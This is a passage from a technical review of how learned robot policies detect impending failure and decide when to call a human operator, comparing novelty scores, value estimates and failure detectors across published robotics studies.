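A similar threshold on the rotation part also caught 19 of the 21 failures but raised 8 false alarms. If the robot called a human whenever either part crossed its threshold, it caught 20 failures and raised 9 false alarms.

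The success rate rose from 47.5% for the policy alone to 95% with calls for help, but a robot that always called for help would presumably have reached about 100%. People finished 23 of the 38 successful trials, and the robot finished the other 15, which is 37.5% of all 40 trials. Thompson and colleagues say that the robot could work autonomously in about 79% of trials, but they count only the 19 trials in which it didn't need help. The more impressive result is that the robot missed only two failures while saving people the work of 15 tasks.

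The thresholds may not transfer to other tasks. In ten trials of a two-armed task, only one of which needed help, the robot called for help seven times using the position threshold. With the rotation threshold, it called only in the trial that needed help, but one failure is too few to show much. The robot also decided whether to call after a single step, so this rule can't respond if the tissue slips later.

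### Scores for policies that can take either route

Many current policies are generative, so they may go left one time and right the next when given the same observation. This helps them learn from demonstrations that perform a task in different ways, but it also means that a spread in their actions may not be a sign of an unfamiliar state.

A diffusion policy is one common type. During training, the computer adds random noise to a demonstrated action chunk, and the network learns to predict the noise. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until an action chunk is left. Lee and colleagues reused the training loss as a novelty score. In its simplest form, the loss is

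L(o, a) = average of ‖ε − ε̂(o, √αₜ a + √(1 − αₜ) ε, t)‖²

where o is the observation, a is the action chunk that the policy has just generated, ε is the noise, ε̂ is the network's prediction of it, and αₜ sets how much of the original chunk is left at noise level t. The robot adds noise to its own chunk in 512 random ways and checks how well the network predicts the noise. At a familiar post, the network should do this well for a chunk that goes left and for one that goes right, so the loss stays low. In most of the tasks, the robot called for help when the loss was above the 99th percentile of the losses on the training data, usually for two checks in a row.

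Lee and colleagues compared this score with the variance of five diffusion policies and with ThriftyDAgger. They trained policies to succeed about half the time and ran 100 episodes per task without human help. Each cell below gives the share of failures in which the rule would have triggered a call for help, then the share of successes in which it would not have.

| Task | Diffusion loss | Ensemble variance | ThriftyDAgger |
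|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 88% / 77% | 81% / 31% | 95% / 21% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, one expert | 83% / 92% | 100% / 11% | 100% / 2% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, two experts | 100% / 52% | 29% / 90% | 58% / 66% |

The two pushing experts turned the block in opposite directions. When the training data included demonstrations from both, the ensemble went from calling for help nearly always to missing most failures. Lee and colleagues think the networks' actions varied so much on the training data, which was used to set the threshold, that unfamiliar states no longer stood out. Varied demonstrations can therefore cause missed failures as well as false alarms. Diffusion loss also did best on a fourth task, plugging in a charger, but the accuracies reported for the other two methods are impossible given the other figures reported for them.

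Diffusion loss can be computed from only the observation, the action chunk and one network. On the pushing task, computing an action and its score took about a quarter as long as with the five-policy ensemble. But the score depends on how a diffusion policy is trained, and Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, point out that the score doesn't carry over directly to flow matching, a related technique that many newer policies use. A network that has thoroughly learned the wrong action could also have a low loss.

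He, Cao and Ciocarlie proposed a related score in *Uncertainty Comes for Free* (2025). As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the score comes from the denoising process, the steps by which the policy turns noise into an action. The policy already runs those steps, so the score should require little extra computation. It still works only for policies that use denoising.

Another approach checks whether successive action chunks agree. A policy might predict 16 steps, carry out 8 and then predict 16 more. The last 8 steps of the old chunk and the first 8 of the new one cover the same period. If they differ a lot, the robot's plan has changed, which may be a sign of trouble. To compute a score called STAC, Agia and colleagues (2024) sample a batch of chunks at each prediction, measure how much successive batches differ over the shared period and add up the differences during the episode. In two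 of the tasks that Römer and colleagues studied, this meant sampling 256 chunks per decision, which may be too many for a small onboard computer.

STAC can also raise a false alarm at the post. Just before the robot commits to a side, half of the sampled chunks go left and half go right. Just after, they all go the same way, so the two batches differ greatly although nothing is wrong. Römer and colleagues also found that adding up the differences delays the alarm, and that the sum detects failures largely because failed episodes last longer. A consistency score also cannot detect a robot that keeps making the same mistake.

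Römer and colleagues tried to handle the post example with entropy, which depends on how many groups the sampled actions fall into and not on how far apart the groups are. The researchers divide space into small cells and compute −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of sampled positions in cell i. If 32 samples split evenly between one cell on the left and one on the right, the entropy is 1 bit. If the samples spread evenly over eight cells, it is 3 bits. The method still requires a batch of samples at every decision.

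### Several scores on the same policy

Römer and colleagues compared seven scores on three simulated and two real tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. Within each task, all the scores ran on the same policy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm, so guessing gives 50%. The last column shows the time of the alarm in the failures each score caught, as a share of the maximum episode length.

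| Score | What it measures | Balanced accuracy | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | Distance of the observation from familiar clusters | 61% | 9% |
| RND-A | Unfamiliarity of the action | 62% | 34% |
| RND-OE | Unfamiliarity of the observation | 67% | 18% |
| STAC | Inconsistency between chunks | 68% | 42% |
| logpZO | Likelihood of the observation | 69% | 35% |
| ACE | Entropy of the sampled actions | 74% | 25% |
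| FIPER | RND-OE and ACE both high | 78% | 30% |

PCA-kmeans detected failures early only because it raised alarms so often, including in about three quarters of successful episodes. FIPER, the method Römer and colleagues propose, caught about 91% of failures but raised a false alarm in 35% of successes. When either of its two scores alone could trigger the alarm, it caught every failure but raised a false alarm in 95% of successes. The rankings also changed from task to task. STAC reached 88% on the chair task but 48% on a block-sorting task, which is no better than chance.

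Zhao and colleagues ran a newer comparison in 2026 on π0.5, a vision-language-action model. Averaged over 11 simulated tasks, the area under the precision-recall curve was 97% for their own monitor of the model's internal features, 94% and 93% for the detectors CRSAIL and FIDeL, 85% for diffusion loss, 72% for the ACC score and 66% for STAC. A random score gets an area equal to the share of episodes that fail, so 66% could be close to guessing if most episodes failed.

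On one picking task, all three detection methods scored lower when the policy was X-VLA instead of π0.5. The internal monitor's area fell from 96% to 61%, diffusion loss's from 87% to 56%, and STAC's from 79% to 27%. X-VLA may have failed less often, which would lower all three figures.

In both comparisons, the team that ran the tests had also proposed the winning score. Römer and colleagues also chose each method's settings using its results on the same five tasks, which probably makes all seven methods look better than they are. Still, STAC did worse than the leading scores in both comparisons, and no score was reliable everywhere.

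### Familiar dangers and harmless novelty

Even a perfect novelty score would miss failures in familiar states, such as the wedged ring. Menda and colleagues explicitly assume that experts keep a safe distance from danger, so states near danger are rare in the data and look unfamiliar. They acknowledge that this fails at "bottlenecks", where the task requires the expert to pass close to danger every time, as a car does at a narrow gate.

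Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, argue that uncertainty can also fade during training. After a robot has visited a dangerous region a few times, the data contain examples from it, the networks' outputs converge and the calls for help stop, even though the region is as dangerous as before. The robot needs less help if those examples show the right action and the policy has learned it precisely enough, but low variance doesn't guarantee that precision. For example, three networks can agree to within a millimetre on a task that allows an error of only half a millimetre.

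The only direct illustration from Xue and colleagues is a single drive in a simulator. The car was heading the wrong way at two moments, and the uncertainty score was low at one of them. They attribute this to the score following the complexity of the scene, which is a different explanation from repeated visits.

They also tested using an ensemble to decide when to call the human. Their own method, AGSA, trains a separate network to make that decision, using people's judgements of whether each call was justified and whether the latest stretch of human control was better than the one before. They replaced that network with an ensemble and left the rest of the training unchanged. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, the final score fell from 94 to 81 on a simulated hopping robot, from 118 to 18 on a walking robot and from 87 to 22 on HalfCheetah. But in these tests a program stood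 in for the human and used the simulator's true rewards to make its judgements, so AGSA's network learned from information about success that the ensemble never had.

In a driving simulator with real people, EnsembleDAgger involved the human too often, in 87% of training steps compared with 40% for AGSA. Its final policy never reached the destination in tests, while AGSA's reached it 40% of the time. The two methods also train their policies differently, so the switching rule alone doesn't explain the gap.

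A detector of unfamiliar states can call the operator when the policy would have succeeded. In the sorting task, Römer and colleagues changed the size of the blocks and the position of the target boxes in 300 of 400 test episodes. The policy succeeded in 57% of the changed episodes and 89% of the unchanged ones. A detector that called the operator in every changed episode, and only those, would make about 129 useful calls and 171 false alarms, a precision of 43%. It would also miss the 11 failures in unchanged episodes.

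In another task, pushing a T-shaped block, missed failures are the bigger problem. The policy failed in 60% of the 150 episodes run under its training conditions and 71% of the 150 run under changed conditions. The same imaginary detector would miss about 90 of the 197 failures because they happened under training conditions. A better threshold would not help, because the detector already identifies every changed episode correctly. A real detector might catch some of these failures, since an episode that starts normally can drift into unfamiliar states.

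## Estimating the chance that the robot will fail on its own

A novelty score may stay low when a failure is familiar, such as the ring wedging against the cylinder as it has many times before. Detecting such a failure requires estimating the risk of failure directly. Reinforcement learning typically does this with a value estimate, which predicts future success from the current state. Imitation learning only teaches a policy which actions to copy, so designers have to train a value estimate as well, usually on data about how the robot's own attempts end.

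### A value for reaching the goal

For ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues define success as reaching a goal set, which in the ring task contains the states with the ring on the cylinder. Suppose the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy πᵣ. If N is the number of steps until it reaches the goal set, the Q-function is

Q(s, a) = E[γᴺ]

E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. An attempt that never reaches the goal adds 0 to the average. (This form of their definition holds because their episodes end at the goal.) If γ were exactly 1, Q would be the plain probability of success. Failure risk is what remains:

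Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

The robot computes this for the action it is about to take, a = πᵣ(s).

One could estimate Q by starting the policy in many states and counting successes, but that would take a huge number of runs. A one-step target is cheaper. If s is already in the goal set, then N = 0 and Q = 1. Otherwise one step passes, and the rest of the attempt starts from the next state s′, which multiplies the value by γ once. The target y is therefore

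y = 1 if s is in the goal set

y = γ · Q(s′, πᵣ(s′)) otherwise

Training minimises ½(Q(s, a) − y)², using bootstrapping as in AIM. Over many updates, the 1 at the goal spreads back to earlier states. The target y always uses the policy's next action, even if an operator made the move from s to s′, so a transition recorded during a rescue can still help to estimate what the robot would achieve alone.

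Hoque and colleagues describe the training data for Q in two ways. Their definition of risk mentions only the operator's transitions, from demonstrations and interventions, but their description of the whole algorithm and their pseudocode also include the robot's transitions. The implementation details support including them, since on the ring task the current policy ran ten new test episodes every 2,000 steps to supply data for Q. The robot's transitions matter because an expert's recordings nearly all end in success, so a network trained only on those would have few examples of a ring that stays wedged.

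### What discounting does to the probability

Q combines the chance of success with the time success takes:

Q = (chance of success) × (average of γᴺ over the successful attempts)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 100 steps has a value of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A robot with a 37% chance of succeeding immediately has about the same value. The three invented states below cannot be distinguished by their values at γ = 0.99, although only one of them is safe.

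| Chance of success | Steps to the goal | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 61% | 50 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 37% | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

At γ = 0.99, any state 69 or more steps from the goal has a risk above 0.5, however good the policy is. A robot that called for help whenever the risk exceeded 0.5 would call at the start of every long episode.

Hoque and colleagues used γ = 0.9999. Their ring episodes last at most 175 steps, and 0.9999¹⁷⁵ is about 0.983, so discounting alone can add at most about 0.017 to the estimated risk. This hardly matters unless the policy's real risks are also only one or two percent, in which case ranking states by estimated risk could partly rank them by distance from the goal.

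With a discount so close to 1, training lowers Q very slowly when the robot is stuck, because the published target contains a 1 for success but no 0 for failure. If the ring stays wedged and the state keeps repeating, training pulls Q towards 0.9999 times its current value. Only Q = 0 satisfies this, but a prediction of 0.5 gets a target of 0.49995, compared with 0.495 at γ = 0.99. An implementation can avoid the problem by giving the last step of a timed-out episode a target of 0. Hoque and colleagues argue that Q only has to be accurate enough to separate risky states from others. That is a fair standard for ranking states, but an estimated risk of 0.3 need not mean that the robot fails three times in ten.

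### Learning values from finished runs

Gokmen, Ho and Khansari (2023), in *Asking for Help*, did without bootstrapping. Their method, Behavioral Cloning Value Approximation (BCVA), waits until a run is over and then works out a target for every state in it:

G(s) = γ^Δ · r

Here r is +1 if the run succeeded and −1 if it failed, and Δ is the number of steps from s to the end of the run. Because failure counts as −1 rather than 0, discounting pulls the value of an early state towards the middle of the scale rather than towards failure. With γ = 0.99, for example, the target 300 steps before the end is 0.05 if the run succeeds and −0.05 if it fails. A value near zero can mean that the end is far off or that the outcome is uncertain, and neither is a reason to call a human yet.

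The robot's task was to open a latched door and drive through the doorway. In one failed run, the value stayed positive while the door swung open, then dropped below −0.3 as the robot's elbow was about to hit the door frame. The robot stopped and signaled for help.

Gokmen and colleagues trained the policy and the value estimate together. A shared network turns the camera's depth image into features. One branch uses these features to compute the action, and another uses them to compute the value. The action branch learns only from expert demonstrations. The value branch also learns from the robot's own runs, so failed runs help shape the shared features without teaching the policy to copy failures. The team had about 2,900 demonstrations and 9,000 robot runs, collected over several months with more than 100 earlier policies in over 50 meeting rooms. A person labelled each run a success or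 a failure. The team kept a quarter of the robot runs, more than 2,000, for testing.

The researchers tried three measures of the distance Δ: elapsed time, robot movement, and change in the camera image. They compared these with a plain classifier that learned to predict the run's outcome from each frame.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 73% | 74% | 82% |
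| BCVA, elapsed time | 82% | 81% | 87% |
| BCVA, robot movement | 84% | 79% | 88% |
| BCVA, image change | 86% | 81% | 89% |

The opening frames of good and bad runs look alike, but the classifier has to learn opposite labels for them. In BCVA, those frames all have targets close to zero. Image change probably did best because it keeps the target the same while a robot is stuck, whereas elapsed time gives different targets to frames that look identical.

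These figures imply that about a third of the test runs failed, and that BCVA raised a false alarm in about 7% of successful runs, compared with 14% for the classifier. (Gokmen and colleagues give 14% for BCVA in their introduction, which seems to be the share of alarms that were false.) Gokmen and colleagues describe using BCVA with a policy that succeeds 85% of the time. At the same error rates, only about two thirds of BCVA's alarms for that policy would be correct.

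The test may also slightly overstate BCVA's performance, because the team chose the alarm settings on the same runs. The best settings triggered the alarm when the value stayed at or below −0.15 for 20 frames, or two seconds. Shortening the wait to half a second lowered the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, only from 0.83 to 0.81. Raising recall to 97% came with 57% false positives.

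BCVA's values also describe earlier policies rather than the one in control. If every new policy is better than the last, as Gokmen and colleagues assume, the estimate is too pessimistic and the robot asks for help too often. If retraining makes the policy worse in some situation, the robot may not ask when it should.

### Using only successful runs

Few teams can collect thousands of failures, and doing so would be dangerous on some robots. FIPER, the method of Römer and colleagues, looks for a combination of unfamiliar observations and scattered actions. It needs only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

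FIPER measures unfamiliarity with two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. The two outputs differ on observations unlike those in the training data, and FIPER adds up the differences over the last few decisions. Because the training data comes only from successful runs, this score could detect a wedged ring, which may be common among all the robot's attempts but rare among its successful ones. However, successful runs don't show which departures from them are harmless, and that may be why FIPER raised so many false alarms.

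A stricter threshold cut false alarms from 35% to 16% of successful runs, but it also reduced the share of failures caught from 91% to 72%. Alarms also came later on average, at 47% of the maximum episode length instead of 30%.

Römer and colleagues point out that plain accuracy rewards waiting, since the outcome is easiest to predict on the last step. They propose a time-weighted accuracy in which a caught failure counts for 1 − t, where t is the time of the alarm as a share of the maximum episode length:

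time-weighted accuracy = ½ × (average credit per failure + share of successes without an alarm)

A detector that flags every run on the first step gets full credit for the failures and none for the successes, so it scores 0.5. A detector that classifies every run correctly but flags failures only on the last step also scores 0.5. FIPER averaged 0.65, the highest of the seven methods tested, ranging from 0.54 on block sorting to 0.83 on pushing a chair.

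### Reading failure from a large policy's features

BCVA and FIPER were built for one task at a time. A vision-language-action model may get an instruction that nobody has tested, so its failure detector has to work on new tasks. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that detects failures from the model's internal features, taken from the last layer before the model computes an action. The hope is that failures produce similar features across tasks. In a two-dimensional map of one model's features, failing runs from different tasks ended up in the same region. One run entered that region when the robot dropped a pot.

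SAFE needs only a success or failure label for each run. One version gives every step a score between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores as the run goes on. Training raises the total for failed runs and lowers it for successful ones. The other version uses an LSTM, a network with a running memory, to score the run so far.

The simulated tests used ten long household tasks from the LIBERO-10 benchmark, with three held out, and two sets of four shorter tasks, with one held out from each set. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. SAFE averaged 81–82% on tasks it had trained on and 77–78% on new ones. The best alternative, which compared features with those of past successes and failures, got 81% and 74%. SAFE also did best on a real robot arm, in a test of 13 tasks with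 30 successes and 30 failures each. SAFE takes less than a millisecond per decision.

The area under the curve uses the highest score from the whole run, so a detector gets the same credit for an alarm at the end as for one at the start. In the version of SAFE that adds up scores, the total can only rise with time, so if failed runs last longer than successful ones, the difference in length alone would separate them to some extent.

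Labelling whole runs causes another problem. A robot may pick up a carrot perfectly and then miss the bowl, but the failure label covers the perfect grasp as well. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, developed a way to find the bad part of a failed run from the same whole-run labels. Their training loss has two parts:

- The highest score in a failed run should exceed the highest score in a successful run by a set margin.
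- Within a failed run, the average score after the steepest rise should exceed the average before it by another margin.

Suppose a failed run has the scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and the highest score in a successful run is 0.3. The two runs' highest scores differ by 0.6, which is less than the margin of 1, so training continues to push them apart. Another part of the loss splits the failed run where the average score rises most, so nobody has to mark when the failure began. Here the split comes at the fourth step, with an average of 0.13 before it and 0.85 from then on. The gap of 0.72 exceeds the margin of 0.5, so this part of the loss is zero.

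The table compares Hide-and-Seek with the version of SAFE that adds up scores, on tasks that neither was trained on. OpenVLA and π0 are vision-language-action models like π0.5, and VLABench is another simulated benchmark.

| Test | Balanced accuracy: SAFE | Balanced accuracy: Hide-and-Seek | Time-weighted accuracy: SAFE | Time-weighted accuracy: Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, OpenVLA | 78% | 83% | 0.59 | 0.66 |
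| LIBERO-10, π0 | 80% | 89% | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| VLABench, π0.5 | 64% | 71% | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Real arm, cube tasks, π0.5 | 80% | 91% | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Real arm, kitchen tasks, π0.5 | 88% | 97% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The better labels seem to explain much of the gain. When Park and colleagues gave every step in a run the same label and changed nothing else, balanced accuracy on LIBERO-10 fell by about 19 percentage points.

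They also had a language model, GPT-5.2, watch videos of the failed runs and mark when each failure began. Hide-and-Seek's alarms came near those times. In some runs, the score began to climb as a book started to slip from the gripper and peaked when the robot dropped an object. An alarm at the first sign of slipping might give an operator a chance to prevent a drop.

### An alarm after the last recoverable moment

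Every failure has a last moment at which an operator could still save the task. Taking control also takes time, so a useful alarm has to satisfy

time of alarm + time to take control ≤ last recoverable moment

Suppose a glass begins to slip at 6 seconds, nobody can save it after 7 seconds, and the operator needs 3 seconds to take control. The alarm has to come by 4 seconds, before anything visible has happened. An alarm at 7.1 seconds could be right every time, but it would come too late for the operator to save the glass. It might still stop the robot from doing more damage or label the run for later training.

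A detector can therefore be more accurate and less useful. Here are two invented ones, each tested on 100 failures and 100 successes.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 95 | 60 |
| Failures flagged in time for a rescue | 15 | 50 |
| False alarms | 10 | 10 |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 75% |

Detector A is more accurate, but an operator who relied on it would lose 85 of the 100 tasks, compared with 50 for Detector B. Time-weighted accuracy only partly corrects this, because it measures how early an alarm comes relative to the length of the episode rather than to the time of the failure. An alarm 30% of the way through is early if the glass falls at 60% but too late if it falls at 20%.

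The last recoverable moment depends on the task and on what the robot does while it waits. The door-opening robot could stop and wait for the operator without making the situation worse, but stopping doesn't help once a glass is slipping. In one real-robot example from *SAFE*, the alarm came after the policy had frozen, and in another it came after an object had slipped from the gripper. An operator can rescue a frozen robot but may not be able to recover the object, depending on what it was and where it landed.

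Some detectors are designed to judge a subtask, such as a grasp, only after it ends. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language model to compare images from before and after each subtask. On three real-world test sets, the model judged between 77% and 86% of subtasks correctly. A verdict at that point is early enough for repeating a missed grasp but too late for preventing a spill. In their survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, Wan and colleagues found that verdicts that take fewer resources and come earlier and more often tend to reveal less about how well the robot did the task.

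Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured early warning directly. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, they counted a failure as caught only if the alarm came at or before the failure time. They defined that time as the point when the mistake became apparent or, if there was no obvious mistake, when a person would take over. Google's Gemini model used video to label each failed run with its failure time and one of ten kinds of failure, such as a failed grasp. The labels cost about one cent per failed run.

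Podolinsky and colleagues' detector, VLA-TuG, also uses an LSTM to read a policy's internal features. It differs from SAFE mainly in its training labels, which mark every step before the failure time as failing and leave out the later steps. They reasoned that the later steps would teach the detector to recognize a run that has already failed, when it needs to recognize one that is about to fail. On LIBERO-X, a larger simulated benchmark, other ways of labelling the steps gave worse early detection.

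This is almost the opposite of Hide-and-Seek, which treats the steps before the failure as normal and learns to keep their scores low. Low scores before the failure help avoid false alarms but leave less signal for warning an operator. Podolinsky and colleagues did not test Hide-and-Seek, so nobody has yet compared the two on early warning.

The next table shows the area under the curve of early catches against false alarms, up to a false-alarm rate of 40%. A detector that flags runs at random on their first step would score about 20%. The SAFE scores are for whichever of its two versions did better on the new tasks. GR00T is another vision-language-action model.

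| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75% | 48% | 40% |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 71% | 47% | 51% |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 68% | 40% | 42% |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar parts | 67% | 47% | 46% |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 68% | 39% | 30% |
| Real robot | 48% | 26% | 25% |

VLA-TuG clearly outperforms SAFE on new skills and on LIBERO-10 with π0.5. In the other tests, the two methods perform similarly or SAFE does better. The real-robot test covered only eight tasks, with one held out at a time, and both methods did little better than guessing on the held-out task.

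Even these figures may overstate how many tasks an operator could save, because an alarm exactly at the failure time counts as early, although the operator still has to take control. For some failures they may understate it, because a robot that has just missed a grasp can often try again. Measuring this would mean letting operators take over at different moments and recording which tasks they could still finish.

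Early warning also works much less well on unfamiliar tasks. On LIBERO-X, VLA-TuG's area fell from 68% to 39% when the test required a skill missing from its training data. A simpler method, which scored each step by its statistical distance from past successes and failures, had the best result on the familiar tasks, at 71%, but fell to 16%.

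## When a value estimate can be trusted in unfamiliar states

A neural network that estimates value returns a number for any state, including one unlike anything in its training data. If the ring slides into a corner that no recorded attempt reached, the network might still output 0.8, which a switching rule would treat as a 20% risk of failure. Nothing in the output shows whether training data supports it. If the estimate is too low, the rule calls the operator unnecessarily, and if it is too high, the robot continues alone in the kind of state where it is most likely to need help.

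### Guesses beyond the data

*RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measured how inaccurate such guesses can be. Its method estimates a policy's performance without running the policy. It trains a Q-function on recorded runs, with a one-step target much like ThriftyDAgger's, and then averages the Q-values of the actions the policy would take at the start of each task. The estimates for an ordinary trained policy were off by only 2% to 6% on each of four sets of simulated LIBERO tasks.

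A further test included a policy that acts at random and never succeeds, so its true value is zero. The Q-function gave it about 0.18 to 0.25 on one set of tasks and 0.36 to 0.55 on two others, values at least as high as those of trained policies. The starting scenes were familiar, but the recorded runs contained no actions like the random ones, so training had not constrained the Q-function's output for them. In an unfamiliar state, a robot's policy has no example to copy and may produce an odd action, so the state and the action may both be unlike the training data.

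World models, which are networks that predict what will happen if the robot takes a given series of actions, can have a similar fault. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions partway through successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. They ran the altered versions in a simulator to see which ones failed. Then they used a released model, Cosmos Policy, to estimate the value of each series on a scale where failure is 0 and success is close to 1.

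| LIBERO task set | Failing actions valued above 0.5 | Successful actions valued at 0.5 or below | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79% | 31% | 50% |
| Spatial | 66% | 37% | 52% |
| Object | 55% | 57% | 46% |
| LIBERO-10 | 3% | nearly 100% | 48% |

The 484 failing series in the first row had an average value of 0.601, compared with 0.603 for successful ones. In the last row, the model gave nearly everything a low value, which is why that row looks much safer. The values may be low because LIBERO-10 tasks are long and the model discounts success by the number of steps remaining. In all four sets, the model did about as well as chance at telling failures from successes.

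For a real robot arm moving a cup, a different model predicted images that resembled success for 65 of 71 failing series. That count came from an automatic image comparison and is probably too high, because in a set of 15 predictions the automatic method judged 13 to resemble success, while a majority of human raters judged 8 to.

Xu and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Suppose the training data contain only one action for each state, a = π(s). Then any predictor f(s, a) fits the data exactly as well as h(s) = f(s, π(s)), which ignores the action. A network can therefore fit the data without learning what a different action would have done. This doesn't prove that real networks ignore actions, and ignoring them matters only when the robot acts differently than it did in the data.

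### How one optimistic error spreads

An error in one unfamiliar state can also spoil the estimates for familiar ones, because bootstrapping trains each value on the next. Here is an invented example with three states:

- In state A, the robot holds the ring above the table.
- In state B, it lowers the ring towards the cylinder.
- In state C, the ring has caught on the rim.

The robot always goes from A to B to C, and it always fails from C, so all three true values are zero. But whenever the robot reached C during data collection, the operator took over and freed the ring. The data show that the operator's action in C leads to a good state, and they contain nothing about the robot's own action there. The network guesses that the robot's action is about as good and gives it 0.80. With γ = 0.99, training then goes like this:

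| Value of the robot's action | In A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Before training on these steps | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| After one update | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| After two updates | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The estimated failure risk is now 20% to 22% in every state, although the robot is certain to fail. Despite this error, the training loss on the recorded robot steps is zero, because each prediction matches its target. A single recording of the robot failing from C, with a final target of 0, would start to correct all three values.

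Learning from finished runs, as BCVA does, avoids this problem if the robot fails without the operator intervening, because the targets for A and B then come directly from the outcome. A run that the operator rescued has no such outcome.

Bootstrapping is still often useful. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes how it can apply information from successful runs to failed ones. For example, a robot folding cloth may grasp the cloth well in a run that later times out. Since the same grasp also occurs in successful runs, the network can learn that it is valuable. The method raised values only for states that resembled known successes, and its accuracy rose much more on successes than it fell on failures. It helped less on a task where the robot never recovered a dropped object. A ring caught on the rim may also look almost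 the same as a ring about to slide down the cylinder, so the network may value the caught ring too highly.

### Data without failures

Human demonstrations contain few failures. If every recorded state leads to a good one, every bootstrapped target is high, and little in the training data teaches the network to give any state a low value. Deng and colleagues tested this by training two versions of their Q-function, one on 50 human demonstrations per task and the other on those demonstrations plus 25 runs per task by partly trained policies. The added runs included failures.

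| LIBERO task set | Error with demonstrations only | Error with policy runs added |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 19% | 3% |
| Object | 29% | 5% |
| Goal | 23% | 2% |
| Long | 31% | 6% |

The error is the difference between the estimated and true values, divided by the true value. The failures may not explain all of the improvement. The second version also had 50% more runs, and the added runs came from the same type of policy as the one being evaluated, so they contained more of the actions that policy would take. A test that added only successful runs from such policies would separate these explanations.

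### A policy that has changed

Retraining the policy can also leave a value estimate out of date, as with BCVA. *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) defines risk for a specific policy, πₖ, where k is the number of the training round. The risk is the probability of failure if the robot carries out its next few actions and then follows πₖ for the time remaining.

Tan and colleagues use a value estimate to shape rewards during training, and their system doesn't call an operator. In each round, the system collects new runs, refits the estimate, freezes it and then updates the policy. They treat the estimate as provisional from each policy update until the next refit. They also calibrate its scores on separate runs, but they did not show that the calibration still holds after a policy update.

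A bootstrapped estimate can reuse old data to some extent, but if the old runs never included the action the new policy would take next, its training target is another guess.

### Disagreement as a warning

One way to detect a guess is to train several value networks and check whether their estimates differ, as EnsembleDAgger does with actions. In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) give unusually clear measurements, though for unfamiliar robot bodies rather than unfamiliar states. They trained a walking policy and a value network with three output heads on simulated robots whose masses, limb sizes, motor limits and other features varied at random. They then froze both networks and searched for a body with a higher predicted value. Finally, they exaggerated the changes from that search and measured how well the robot actually walked.

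In the table, column 0 is the original body, and the other column numbers are how many times the changes were applied. The return is the total reward in simulation. It has a different scale from the predicted value, so only their trends can be compared.

| Robot | Measure | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 (four legs) | Return | 41.0 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 38.6 |
| | Predicted value | 5.63 | 6.02 | 5.98 | 4.52 |
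| | Disagreement | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| MIT Humanoid | Return | 30.4 | 31.4 | 30.6 | 4.4 |
| | Predicted value | 5.32 | 5.46 | 5.48 | 5.03 |
| | Disagreement | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Golem (six legs) | Return | 19.7 | 21.2 | 9.6 | 5.0 |
| | Predicted value | 4.96 | 5.20 | 5.34 | 2.20 |
| | Disagreement | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.26 |

Between the last two columns, the humanoid's return fell by 86%, but its predicted value fell by only 8%. Golem's predicted value peaked when its return had already halved. Disagreement was a much better indicator, since it rose sharply wherever the return collapsed.

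Bohlinger and Peters say that disagreement rises clearly before the collapse, but this depends on the robot. At the humanoid's last good measurement, disagreement was only 0.02. A shared threshold low enough to give a warning at that point would also flag the Go2's original body, which walked well. Each robot would need its own threshold, and finding one requires some examples of collapse.

The search also shows that maximising a value estimate can reduce the actual return. With no penalty for moving away from the original body, the Go2's predicted value rose from 2.4 to 6.2 while its return fell from 27.6 to 8.7. With the penalty, both rose. A switching rule only monitors the value, so it doesn't steer the robot towards errors like this, but a policy trained to increase the same estimate might.

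### Checking novelty before risk

Hoque and colleagues argue that a learned risk estimate should be trusted only near the states it was trained on. ThriftyDAgger therefore calls the operator in any sufficiently novel state, whatever the estimated risk. Without the novelty check, the robot succeeded in 12 of 20 ring-task trials with help available, compared with 20 of 20 for the full method. It called the operator about 0.3 times per successful trial instead of 1.4. This suggests that the risk estimate alone missed many failures, although the two versions also had different policies because they had trained on different handovers.

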